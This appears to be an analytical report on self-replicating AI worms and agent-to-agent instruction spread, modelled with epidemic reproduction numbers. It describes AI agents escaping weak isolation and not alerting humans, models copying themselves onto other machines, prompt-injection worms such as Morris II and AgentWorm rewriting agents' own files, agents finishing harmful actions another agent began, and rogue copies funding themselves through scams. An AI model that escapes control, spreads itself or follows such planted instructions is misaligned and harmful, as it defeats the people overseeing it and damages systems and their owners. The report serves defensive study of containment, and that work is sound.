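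Cotra's forecast goes well beyond what happened in July. These agents were trying to pass a test, and METR found very little reasoning about how to hide from people. They also got in one another's way and misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, and a few refused to take part in the attack. Cotra agrees that they made little effort to stay hidden, but she worries that future agents might try harder, and then there may be no outage to reveal them. A company also couldn't count on other agents to report them, since METR found that at most six agents considered alerting a human and none did so.

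Weak isolation explains how the agents got out better than it explains why they rebuilt the board so quickly. Stronger isolation would have kept them away from Hugging Face, but agents inside a sealed network can still leave notes for one another in any storage they share. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to separate their storage completely, or change the training and the impossible tasks that led them to look for help.

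## AI worms that find their own way into each machine

The OpenAI agents found new ways into other systems but did not copy themselves. The worms Code Red and WannaCry each spread through one particular flaw, so one patch kept each of them out. A worm built on a language model could copy itself and look for a different way into each machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built such a worm and released it in a sealed laboratory network (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026).

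### The Toronto experiment

The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, set up 33 virtual machines to resemble a company's network. The machines included Linux and Windows servers, workstations and smart home devices. Each had at least one planted weakness, either a published software flaw or a common mistake such as a default password. The researchers started the worm on one machine belonging to the attacker, left it alone for seven days, and repeated this 15 times.

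The worm consists of a language model and a program that gives the model information about each target, stores what the model has learned and carries out its instructions. The model came out in 2025, and anyone can download its weights. It needs one high-end graphics processor (GPU), and five of the 33 machines were meant to represent machines with one. After capturing such a machine, the worm can install a copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines send their queries to a machine that has the model. The attacker therefore pays nothing for computing, and no AI company can cut off the worm's access to the model.

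On average, the worm identified the planted weakness on 31.3 of the 33 hosts, gained administrator access to 23.1 and started a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62%. It needed about five days to reach half the network. Only 44% of its attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded, mostly because the model wrote faulty code. But other copies tried again with different approaches, so the worm eventually broke into 70% of the hosts.

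The team also added three hosts with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. Given public documents about the flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It did not have to discover the flaws, and the documents for two of them included instructions for exploiting them. Guan and colleagues expect that such a worm could use a new flaw within hours of its publication, whereas organisations in 2025 took about 16 days to fix half of the known exploited flaws on their systems.

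The main runs made spreading easier by letting every copy use a shared pool of GPUs outside the test network, even after the worm had captured a host that was supposed to have its own GPU. The researchers did this to save hardware. They tested model installation separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. They note that a real worm might spread more slowly if many copies had to share one captured GPU.

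Nobody removed any copies during the seven days, so the experiment can't provide a reproduction number, which depends on how long copies survive. It also can't show how the worm would respond to a patch, because the researchers did not patch hosts during the runs. The worm used different routes into different hosts, but the researchers did not test whether it could return to a repaired host by a second route.

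### Why one patch may achieve little

If a host has several weaknesses, closing one may barely reduce the chance that a worm captures it. In the threshold formula, such a fix has a low efficacy *e*. With *R*₀ = 5, *e* must be above 80%, or the copies persist even if every host has the fix. A correctly installed patch easily exceeds 80% against a worm that has only one way in.

Now suppose that each host has four independent weaknesses, and that a visiting copy has a 50% chance of getting in through each one. All four attempts fail only about 6% of the time, so the visit succeeds 94% of the time. After operators patch one weakness, it still succeeds 88% of the time, which makes the efficacy of that patch about 7%. In general, if a host has *n* weaknesses, operators close *k* of them, and each open one works with probability *p*, then

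*e* = 1 − [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)] / [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]

The example gives these results:

| Weaknesses closed | Chance that a visit succeeds | Fix efficacy | Successors per copy if every host has the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 0% | 5 |
| One | 88% | 7% | 4.7 |
| Two | 75% | 20% | 4 |
| Three | 50% | 47% | 2.7 |
| All four | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Closing three of the four weaknesses on every host would not end the outbreak, even if the worm were less skilful. As *p* gets smaller, the efficacy of those three patches rises towards 75% but never reaches the required 80%. Against a more skilful worm, the first few patches are almost useless, because it can get in through any weakness left open. Repeated attempts have a similar effect, as they did with the Toronto worm.

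Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the project, told the University of Toronto that "every door you close is one less way in". That is true, though in this example closing the fourth door does more than closing the first three together.

If a worm keeps trying until it gets in, a host is protected only when it has no usable weakness left. Suppose each host starts with *n* weaknesses, operators close each weakness on a share *c* of hosts, and a host's missing one patch doesn't change its chance of missing another. The share of fully protected hosts is then *c*ⁿ. To protect 80% of hosts with four weaknesses each, operators must close each weakness on about 95% of hosts. With ten weaknesses, they must close each on about 98%.

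Patching in 2025 left about 9% of instances open indefinitely. At that rate, 83% of hosts with two weaknesses would eventually be safe, but only 75% of hosts with three. A worm with *R*₀ = 5 that can use any of the three could therefore persist, although the same rate of patching would stop a worm that relied on only one. In practice, a neglected machine tends to miss many patches at once, so more of the other machines are fully protected than this calculation suggests. But neglected machines also tend to be close together, which helps copies persist.

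New flaws also make protected hosts vulnerable again, so operators must keep patching quickly for as long as the worm might return. Other defences work whichever flaw the worm exploits. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks so that each machine can reach only a few others, and checking every request for access. Their test network had no such divisions, so a copy on any host could attack all the rest.

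### Replication tests elsewhere

In 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could start a separate working copy of themselves without human help, though the systems did not have to break into another computer. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested a wider set of abilities with RepliBench, a collection of 86 tasks that includes obtaining computing resources and keeping copies running for long periods. They concluded that the five leading models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but could already do many of the tasks involved and were improving rapidly.

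Palisade Research, a US group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, then combined copying with hacking. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an agent had to break into another machine and install a working model there, along with the software and instructions to continue. The Decoder reports that the success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% within a year. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, those figures are for Anthropic's models, and the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33%.

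Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the 81% rate by installing Qwen, a smaller model whose weights are public, rather than by copying itself. The new copy would run on Qwen and presumably succeed about as often as Qwen did, which was 33% of the time for the 27-billion-parameter version. Every later generation would also run on Qwen, so Qwen's success rate matters more for long-term growth than Claude's.

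Qwen could also continue the chain. In one run it moved from a machine in the United States to others in Canada, Finland and India, and each successful move took about 50 minutes. Palisade's researchers note that a leading model acting on its own would have to steal or recreate its weights before it could copy itself, and might then need specialised hardware. They expect better small models to reduce these obstacles.

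The researchers in these hacking tests told the agents to spread. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of one Claude model instead received competing goals for rewriting the same software, and used self-copying malware against one another. An agent may therefore start a self-copying population to achieve an unrelated goal.

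### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

Palisade's Qwen agent ran on a GPU designed for data centres. On October 12, 2026, two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether a population could manage without such hardware. Their report covers several separate experiments:

- A model with 9 billion parameters worked out how to get an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware.
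- The researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, each with 4 GB of memory. It ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second.
- They released a worm in a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

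Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Small models that can spread across household devices may follow soon after. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the researchers call the date a rough estimate.

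*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that small models left notes for later copies, and that success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If *R*₀ rose in proportion, a worm's *R*₀ would rise from 3 to 5.6, and the critical coverage for a perfect fix would rise from 67% to 82%. Operators who calculated their target from the first generation would then fix too few machines to stop the worm.

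### Is there really no central point to shut off?

Anthropic's argument concerns who controls the hardware. The largest models run in data centres, where their developers can watch and stop them. But anyone can download a small open-weight model, and no company decides where it runs. If each group of captured devices ran its own copy, defenders could not stop every copy by closing one account or server.

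Switching off one server would have stopped the spread of the worm that Zhou and Freeman tested. The imitation devices were too small to run the model directing the worm, so the model ran on that separate server. The claim that there would be nothing to shut off applies only to the worm they forecast.

A worm like Toronto's would depend on a few machines instead of one. If defenders cleaned the five GPU hosts and shut down the attacker's machine, the copies elsewhere would have no model to use. Like immunising the hubs of a network, this can fail if defenders miss even one, because a single GPU host could serve all the remaining copies. GPUs are also much more common in some networks than in this one.

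If a worm splits its model across 15 cheap devices, each holding a different part, the model stops when any one of them fails, unless there is a spare copy of that part. If defenders cleaned 10% of the devices at random, only about 21% of the groups would still have all 15, so most copies would stop working, at least until the remaining devices formed new groups. A worm could reduce this problem by storing spare parts, but each copy would then need more devices.

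### What limits the spread

The 15 TV boxes together can produce 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day. Guan and colleagues report that their worm called its model hundreds of times for each target. If capturing one host took 300 calls of 500 tokens each, the boxes would need about four and a half days per host. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect the number of infected devices to double only every few days.

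A doubling time of three days would give defenders much more time than earlier worms did. If they removed 99% of the copies, the worm would take about 20 days to return to its previous size. In that time, at the 2025 pace, organisations would patch about half of the open instances of a known flaw. Defenders could also end the outbreak without patching if they found and removed copies within about four days on average.

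Faster hardware would leave defenders less time to respond to a worm. Palisade's agent took 50 minutes per move, and Guan and colleagues expect their worm's five days to shrink as models and chips improve.

The model is a large file. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up roughly 14 to 54 GB, depending on how much its weights are compressed, while Code Red needed a few kilobytes. Over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, sending 14 GB takes about an hour and a half. A company's network could send it in two minutes, but someone might notice the transfer. Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm could instead download the weights from a public site. That would look more like ordinary traffic, but the worm would then depend on sites whose operators can block the download.

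The Toronto worm was also easy for monitoring software to detect, because it made unusual connections and reused stolen passwords across many machines. Its designers deliberately gave it no means of hiding, and they warn that someone else might add one.

### The sceptics' case

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the widely used Linux distribution Rocky Linux, called Anthropic's experiment "engineered to succeed". As Nolan reports, he objected that the researchers' own software launched the models, that the models were instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge the lack of a password and call their result an upper bound on real-world success.

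Similar objections apply to the other tests. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes an expert, O'Reilly, who pointed out that Palisade had planted the flaws its agents exploited. In *No one has done this in the wild*, security experts noted that the agents worked in simplified settings and produced detectable traffic. Every host in the Toronto network had a weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall.

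These objections matter for the threshold because a well-protected network already has high coverage. A worm with *R*₀ = 5 would die out if nine in ten hosts had no weakness it could use and it couldn't tell in advance which hosts were vulnerable. An experiment in which every host is vulnerable shows that copying is possible, but not that a population could sustain itself on a typical company's network.

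The planted weaknesses were realistic, however, because Guan and colleagues chose them from standard lists, including one of flaws attackers are known to have used. Some real populations of devices are also almost as exposed as Anthropic's test machines. Kimwolf's operators captured about 1.8 million devices, mainly Android TV boxes, without needing an AI model to find a way in.

O'Reilly also said that, as far as he knew, nobody had released a worm with its own language model outside a laboratory. There was still no public report of one by October 2026. The closest cases depend on models that companies host. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google Gemini before choosing its next action. It can continue if one of the four is unavailable, so the companies would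 have to act together to stop it. But using hosted models to choose actions is a much smaller step than carrying a model from machine to machine.

The absence of real cases is reassuring about the present, but it is weaker evidence about what is possible. Criminals can already build botnets of millions of devices with ordinary malware, so they may have had little reason to try something slower and more complicated. The Anthropic forecast will be easier to judge in early 2027, when researchers can check whether any small model completes the eight-machine test.

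### GovAI's estimates of the damage

A person could also use AI to write a conventional worm that carries no model. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a paper for the AI policy research group GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimated how much damage such worms could do by encrypting or destroying data. They put the cost of two 2017 worms at about $1 billion for WannaCry and about $10 billion for NotPetya. They think either could have caused around $100 billion in damage with modest changes to its code.

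They think the hardest part of making such a worm is finding an "elite exploit", their term for an attack that works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and needs no action by the victim. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round. The respondents considered a world in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months.

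In that world, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. The median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. In a separate calculation that counted only the first major worm attack, Halstead and Righetti put the added damage at roughly $1–10 billion a year. They describe all these figures as rough guides to scale, because the sample was small and the evidence patchy.

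The survey is also dated. The median expert expected AI to reach the required level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in 2026, was much better at writing exploits than earlier models. The estimates also leave out worms like Toronto's, which don't need an elite exploit if they can find enough ordinary weaknesses.

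Respondents thought that giving defenders four months with a new model before its public release would reduce the risk, though several doubted that four months was long enough. The patching records support that doubt. Even if defenders found a flaw and had a patch ready on the first day, about 10% of hosts would still be open after four months at the 2025 patching pace. That would be enough for a fast-copying worm to persist using only that flaw, and a worm with several other routes could persist even if it copied itself much more slowly.

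## Instructions that spread from one AI agent to another

An instruction can spread between AI agents in a few sentences of text, while a worm that carries its own language model has to move many gigabytes to each new machine. One agent reads a message, follows the instruction in it, and copies that instruction into something another agent will read. No program copies itself, and the models' weights don't change. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 picked up methods from one another in a similar way.

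In the basic model, the agents are now the hosts, and the instruction takes the place of the copy. Operators clean an agent by deleting the instruction from its memory and files. They immunise an agent by changing it so that it won't follow the instruction if it reads it again.

### Morris II and Agent Smith

In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated Morris II, a self-copying instruction for AI e-mail assistants. The assistants stored incoming mail and searched it for useful material whenever they drafted a message. A malicious e-mail made the assistant copy the e-mail's text into the draft, and sending the draft put that text in the next assistant's store. According to *AgentWorm*, the spread stopped once assistants no longer retrieved the malicious e-mail.

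Agent Smith, also from 2024, used a picture. In a simulation of a million agents, one altered image in a single agent's memory spread as the agents chatted in pairs. In each round, half of the agents asked a question about a picture and the other half answered. Only the agents asking questions passed their pictures on. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, restate the equation for the infected share *r*:

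*dr/dt* = *β r* (1 − *r*)/2 − *γ r*

Here *β* is the chance that an infected agent infects the one it questions, and *γ* is the chance that an infected agent recovers each round. This is the basic model with *R*₀ = *β*/(2*γ*). The infection dies out if *β* is below 2*γ*, and otherwise the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*. Even if every question from an infected agent passed the image on, the infection would die out if more than half of the infected agents recovered each round.

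### AgentWorm's two reproduction numbers

OpenClaw is free software for running a personal AI agent, and had more than 40,000 active instances in April 2026. When it starts, each agent reads plain-text files that tell it how to behave, and it can edit those files. *AgentWorm* describes a message that persuades an agent to add instructions to one of them. From then on, the agent follows the instructions at every start and passes them to other agents in shared chats. Restarting the agent doesn't remove the instructions, although restarting a camera infected with Mirai does remove the malware. In all 90 trials that tested this, the instructions were still in the agent's file after five restarts.

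The researchers ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network, using five language models. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent saved the instructions, carried them out after a restart and passed them on. The success rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5.

To project these rates onto 40,000 agents, they assumed that each agent meets five others per interaction cycle. An infected agent then infects between 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 and 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per cycle. The paper's graphs label these numbers *R*₀, but a reproduction number is the total number of new infections an agent causes while it is infected, not the number per cycle. If operators clean 5% of infected agents each cycle, an infection lasts about 20 cycles.

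The paper therefore also calculates a second number. If an agent infects *n* others per cycle and operators clean a share *γ* of infected agents per cycle, then

*R*₀ = ln(1 + *n*) / −ln(1 − *γ*)

With 5% cleaned, this gives 21 to 32. With half cleaned, it gives 1.6 to 2.4. The threshold formula then gives the critical coverage:

| Infected agents cleaned per cycle | *R*₀ | Coverage needed, perfect fix | Coverage needed, efficacy 0.8 |
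|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 to 32 | 95–97% | none is enough |
| 50% | 1.6 to 2.4 | 37–58% | 46–72% |

An operator who confused the two numbers and put 2.0 or 4.2 into the coverage formula would aim to immunise 50% or 76% of agents. Both targets are far too low when cleaning is slow.

The table may still be optimistic, because its results depend on how the model treats a cycle. Suppose that agents infect others during each cycle, and operators then clean half of all infected agents, including the new ones. The infection shrinks only if each infected agent infects fewer than one other per cycle. Reducing that number from 2.0 or 4.2 to below one requires coverage of 50% or 76%, respectively, with a perfect fix, and 63% or 95% with an efficacy of 0.8. If operators clean only 5% of infected agents per cycle, even a perfect fix requires coverage of 97% or 99%.

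All these figures are projections from laboratory success rates, and nobody has observed such an outbreak. The model assumes that every agent runs the default settings and is equally likely to meet any other. Real chats contain other messages that distract an agent, and people who might notice an odd request. When agents had to pass the instructions on in their own words, the wording weakened, and chains lasted an average of three steps out of a possible five. Real reproduction numbers are therefore probably lower. But if cleaning is slow, the instructions would die out by themselves only if the estimates were more than 20 times too high.

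Some evidence suggests that such instructions can arise without an outside attacker. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a September 2026 report in which OpenAI describes self-copying instructions that emerged while it was training its models against attacks. The instructions copied themselves into e-mails, files and Slack messages, though OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulated tools.

### Assistants that share only files

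An instruction can spread between agents that never talk to one another. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested assistants that each served one person and had a private memory. Their users exchanged ordinary files, such as reports and notes. An assistant that read a malicious instruction in a file might save it in memory, then write it into a new file for someone else. The attacker also ran a server that restored the instruction's full wording whenever an assistant sent the server a file.

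In the main tests, with three to twelve assistants, infection spread from a single file to 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In larger tests with 30 assistants, each one infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others. At those rates, a perfect fix applied at random would have to reach 23% to 52% of assistants to stop the spread. But nobody cleaned any assistants during the tests, so these numbers partly reflect how long the tests ran.

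In the larger tests, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose files others read most widely in its run. This suggests screening the most-read assistants first, much as defenders immunise the hubs of a network. If each infected assistant infects 2.1 others on average, defenders have to block 52% of transmissions to stop the spread. They could reach that level by blocking about three-quarters of the transmissions from the top 20%, without screening the other assistants.

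But defenders would have to identify these assistants in advance, and the percentages alone don't show that they can. Apart from the first few, each infected assistant received the instruction from one other, so the average one infected about 0.9 others. In the basic model, all copies are equally infectious and differ only by chance. Even so, with an average of 0.9 successors, 53% of copies have none, and the top 20% produce about 67% of all successors. The link between spreading the instruction and being widely read is better evidence for targeted screening, although it rests on only three cases.

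Files need screening too. In one run, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and 22 of the run's 30 infections traced back to it.

### Finishing what another agent started

A model that refuses a harmful request may still carry out the same action if another agent seems to have begun it. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent tested this with a set of 20 tasks called RogueHandoff-20. A model received a normal task, a direct harmful request or the record of an earlier session. That record ended just as the earlier agent was about to take a prohibited action, and the only new message was "Continue".

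Across four models, the rate of harmful actions was 0–5% on normal tasks and 40–95% after the model received the earlier record. The rate with the record was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the model received the same harmful request directly. A company that tests a fix only with direct requests may therefore overestimate how well the fix works.

In the Tencent model of how such behaviour spreads, the reproduction number is

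*R*₀ = *d q*

where *d* is the number of sessions that receive an affected session's work before it recovers, and *q* is the chance that each one takes up the harmful plan. If *q* is 0.4, the behaviour spreads when *d* is above 2.5. If *q* is 0.95, it spreads when *d* is just over one.

The test measured whether a model took the harmful action, not whether it passed the plan on, so it can't be used to estimate *q*. The Tencent team states that it did not demonstrate a self-spreading outbreak. It also used a model with weakened safeguards to write the earlier records, so they may differ from what agents would send one another. Each model attempted each task once, so a rate of 5% is a single case, and much rarer failures would not show up.

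### Closing the technical route but not the persuasive one

Suppose that operators close most of the security holes through which one agent could break into another. An affected agent might still persuade others to do what it wants. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, add the two routes together:

*R* = *c q* + *c′ p*

Here *c* is the number of agents that one agent can reach through technical links, and *q* is the chance that an attack along a link succeeds. The variable *c′* is the number of agents that one agent can send text to, and *p* is the chance that each accepts the request.

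In one example, the technical route contributes 0.8 and persuasion 0.4. Spread by either route alone would die out, but together they give 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1, and an outbreak can reach 31% of agents. An operator who had lowered the technical contribution from 3 to 0.8 might reasonably but wrongly think the system was safe. If persuasion alone contributes more than 1, closing every technical hole is not enough. At 1.5, for example, an outbreak could still reach about 58% of agents.

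The numbers are illustrative, and adding them assumes that a persuaded agent spreads the problem by both routes. If it can only persuade others, the larger of the two numbers determines whether there is an outbreak, so 0.8 and 0.4 would not cause one. Nagaraj and Lee think the assumption usually holds when agents share a workspace, because the harmful action is often writing something that other agents will read.

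Operators sometimes run several different models so that one exploit can't affect them all. This may help less against persuasion because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, a false pretext targets a task and not a particular piece of software. The AgentWorm trials support this concern. They used fixed message templates for all five models, and the attacks had an overall success rate of 40% against even the most resistant one.

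### Warnings, sandboxes and resistant models

The easiest way to make an agent more resistant is to warn it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs and goals that agents spread by persuasion. They put one agent with such a belief into a team of six coding agents. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune.

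Warnings worked much less well against AgentWorm. The strongest one told agents never to change their own files because of a message, a web page or an add-on. It reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 37%, an efficacy of about 43%. If every agent had this warning, an infected agent would still infect about 1.85 others per cycle, so AgentWorm would persist even if operators cleaned half of the infected agents each cycle.

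A difference between the two attacks may explain this. AgentWorm's message looks like a routine setup step. Once an agent saves it, the malicious instruction can be in the same trusted file as the warning. The researchers found that agents often gave both the same authority and followed the more specific one.

OpenClaw also has settings that don't depend on the model's judgement, including one that restricts the commands an agent can run. This restriction stopped the harmful commands in every trial, but agents still passed the instructions on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without it. An operator who looked only for damage would think the fix had worked, even though the instructions were still spreading.

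The other setting runs an agent's tools in a sandbox that discards changes to its files at the end of each session. This stopped the worm in every trial. It would presumably also discard changes the owner wanted to keep, which may be one reason so few people use it. The researchers examined 82 readable configuration files that OpenClaw users had published on GitHub. None turned the sandbox on, and only three restricted commands. Published files may not represent all users, but they suggest that almost no one uses the one setting that stopped the worm.

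Restrictions also take up people's time. One OpenClaw user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands before switching to a weaker setting.

Better models make attacks more expensive, but it is unclear whether better models can prevent them. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the search for an instruction that spread among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants took 4,002 test jobs. The researchers stopped the search on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, and they warn against treating that result as evidence of immunity. GPT-5.6 Luna had looked similarly resistant at a comparable stage.

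### Quarantine and memory resets

Quarantine lowers the reproduction number by reducing contact between agents. In AgentWorm's projection, if operators clean half of the infected agents, the instructions die out when each agent meets only one other per cycle but persist when each meets two. Going from five contacts to one would seriously hinder agents that are supposed to work together. The Tencent paper cites earlier research in which defences that limited the spread of malicious instructions also made agents worse at collaborating, but it gives no figure for the loss.

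Quarantine also has to block every route. The Tencent team examined mini-SWE-agent, a coding tool that can run each agent in a separate container. By default the containers shared a network, and the team could send information from one to another. Switching the network off stopped this. Other tools already kept their containers apart, so operators have to check the system they use.

Connections that change over time add another difficulty, because links that are absent now can appear later. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, built an artificial network of 16,384 nodes whose links rotated through 14 phases. No link joined the two halves of the network 93% of the time, yet separating them permanently required blocking 8,192 links. A defender who watched half of the cycle had a 50% chance of finding those links. The difference between brief and long observation was much smaller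 on the real Internet, where two years of records showed at most twice as many links to block as a single day did. Networks of AI agents that choose new contacts for each task could fall anywhere between these two cases.

A memory reset removes the instruction from an agent, but the agent can adopt it again from the next infected file. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, one chain of infections paused for more than 20 time steps and then resumed, because its files were still in circulation. Operators would need to find those files as well, or reset every agent and withdraw the files at the same time. A reset also erases everything useful the agent has learned about its user.

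Searching for the original text may not find every infected file or memory. Papadopoulos and colleagues passed ideas along chains of up to ten agents. Each agent forgot its conversation afterwards and relied on its files. The agents often reworded the message until little of the original idea was left, but the message kept spreading.

Operators could instead check each entry before an assistant saves it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested an existing classifier that looks for instructions that seem to come from someone other than the user. The classifier caught every infected memory from the main attack. But it also flagged four of 24 harmless memories that were worded like instructions, so an assistant that relied on it might fail to save roughly one in six legitimate requests of that kind. An attacker could also try to write instructions that the classifier misses.

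### A cure that spreads by itself

Wu and colleagues tried to spread a fix the same way the infection spreads. Their method, Cowpox, works against infectious images of the Agent Smith type. These images spread because an agent searches its album for a picture that suits the conversation, and the attacker has altered the image so that it ranks first. A Cowpox agent checks the answers that images produce. When it finds a malicious answer, it makes a harmless picture that ranks even higher in the same search. Other agents then choose and pass on the harmless picture instead of the infectious one.

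The team put Cowpox on four of 128 agents, or about 3%. Without it, the infected share climbed to at least 99%. With it, the share peaked at between 55% and 78%, depending on the attack, and fell to about 3% or less by round 50. An ordinary patch would need to cover far more agents, but Cowpox's cure also spread to agents that the defenders did not control. Cowpox works if the cure converts infected agents faster than the infectious image converts cured ones. Hajime, by contrast, could protect only devices that were not already infected with Mirai.

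The cure came too late for most agents, since 84% to 92% of them had been infected at least once by round 32. This may be acceptable if an infected agent only writes offensive text, but not if it can delete a database or send out passwords in a single round. Putting Cowpox on 16 agents lowered the infection peak to about 40%.

Without an attack, Cowpox had almost no effect on the quality of the agents' answers. During an outbreak, the agents kept choosing the same one or two cure pictures, which made their conversations repetitive. The cure also could not restore all the information the infection had displaced. Protection lasted only until an agent deleted the cure from its album to make room for newer pictures.

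The researchers also let an attacker capture the cure and use it to build a new infectious image. The second outbreak was much smaller than the first because the new image had to outrank the cure, which already ranked very high, and still make agents misbehave. But they tested Cowpox in only one simulated setting, where every agent used the same model.

The method would need a different design to work against AgentWorm. An OpenClaw agent loads all its instruction files at every start, so a cure could not displace the malicious text just by ranking higher. It would have to get the agent to edit its own files, and an agent that accepts such a request from a stranger is still vulnerable to the next worm.

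## Plans for removing a rogue AI population

Memory resets, quarantine and a spreading cure all work on agents that somebody still runs and can change. A rogue population would run on machines that its opponents don't control, possibly in many countries. Plans for removing such a population are mostly untested.

### Copies that pay their own way

In November 2024 three researchers at METR, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, described a threat they called rogue replication. Copies of an AI model escape their developer's control, earn money, and spend it on hardware to run more copies. A copy might make money from scams or from freelance work under a false name, then rent servers or buy processors. The researchers thought that authorities could not practically track down well-hidden clusters of computers running the copies. They disagreed about how large the population could grow.

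The argument about hidden clusters depends on how the copies organise themselves. They might split into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own accounts, hosting companies and security habits, so that investigators who found one cell would learn little about the others. Police have struggled to eliminate hacker networks and insurgent groups, even with large resources. But a population that is very hard to eliminate might still stay small, because copies would compete for processors with companies that can pay more, and sellers would probably check buyers more carefully once they knew of the threat.

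Growth would depend on profit. If a copy earns *y* dollars a day, costs *c* dollars a day to run and survives for *T* days on average, and a new copy costs *K* dollars to set up, then

*R*₀ = (*y* − *c*) *T* / *K*

Suppose a copy earns $70 a day, pays $50 a day for its hardware and lasts 100 days, and a new copy costs $1,000. Its *R*₀ is 2. If banks and payment companies reduce its earnings to $60 a day, *R*₀ falls to 1, so losing a seventh of its income halves its rate of reproduction. A copy on stolen hardware has almost no running costs, so the same loss would only lower its *R*₀ from 7 to 6. These numbers are illustrative, but financial controls would probably work much better against copies that rent their hardware than against copies that steal it.

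METR has since examined whether real agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run by themselves without human knowledge or permission. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to remove within months.

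### What different copies depend on

The easiest copies to stop would be those that call a model on a company's servers. The company could close their accounts, but it would first have to tell rogue copies from paying customers. It could instead switch the model off, which would avoid that problem but cut off every customer too.

Copies that carry their own weights have no such provider, so somebody has to find the hardware, or cut off its power or network connection. Their size is a weakness because it slows copying. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up roughly a terabyte, which would take more than nine days to upload at 10 megabits a second.

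Some copies might consist of little more than instructions and memories. The text files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another take up about 50 kilobytes, which an ordinary internet connection could send in a fraction of a second. The rest of the software is free to download. An agent could copy its files to a rented server, start the software there and connect it to any available model. It might use a free hosting plan or pay with details its owner had given it.

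An agent that can switch models is much harder for providers to cut off. Suppose four providers each independently detect and refuse 90% of new rogue copies. A copy that can try all four still has a 34% chance of finding a model to run on. If each copy would otherwise make an average of 5 successors (an *R*₀ of 5), it now makes 1.7, so the population keeps growing. If the providers shared their detections, so that a copy refused by one was refused by all, each copy would make only 0.5 successors.

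| What the copy carries | What it needs to run | Who could cut it off | What might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tied to one hosted model | That model and an account | The company that hosts the model | Files that work again if access returns |
| Its own weights | Suitable processors and power | Whoever controls the hardware | Stored weights |
| Instructions and memories | Any capable model and a small server | All suitable providers together, unless a downloadable model will do | Text files that fit almost anywhere |

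A new model might refuse the agent's instructions and so change its behaviour. This offers only partial protection, since AgentWorm's fixed messages worked on all five models tested. Agents would also edit their own files, and versions that happened to spread well would become more common.

### Global options in the RAND study

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examines three drastic responses to copies that have already spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, an Internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. Vermeer chose them because they might work worldwide and the United States could conceivably use them alone at short notice. He does not estimate what share of copies each would reach, but his figures put some limits on it.

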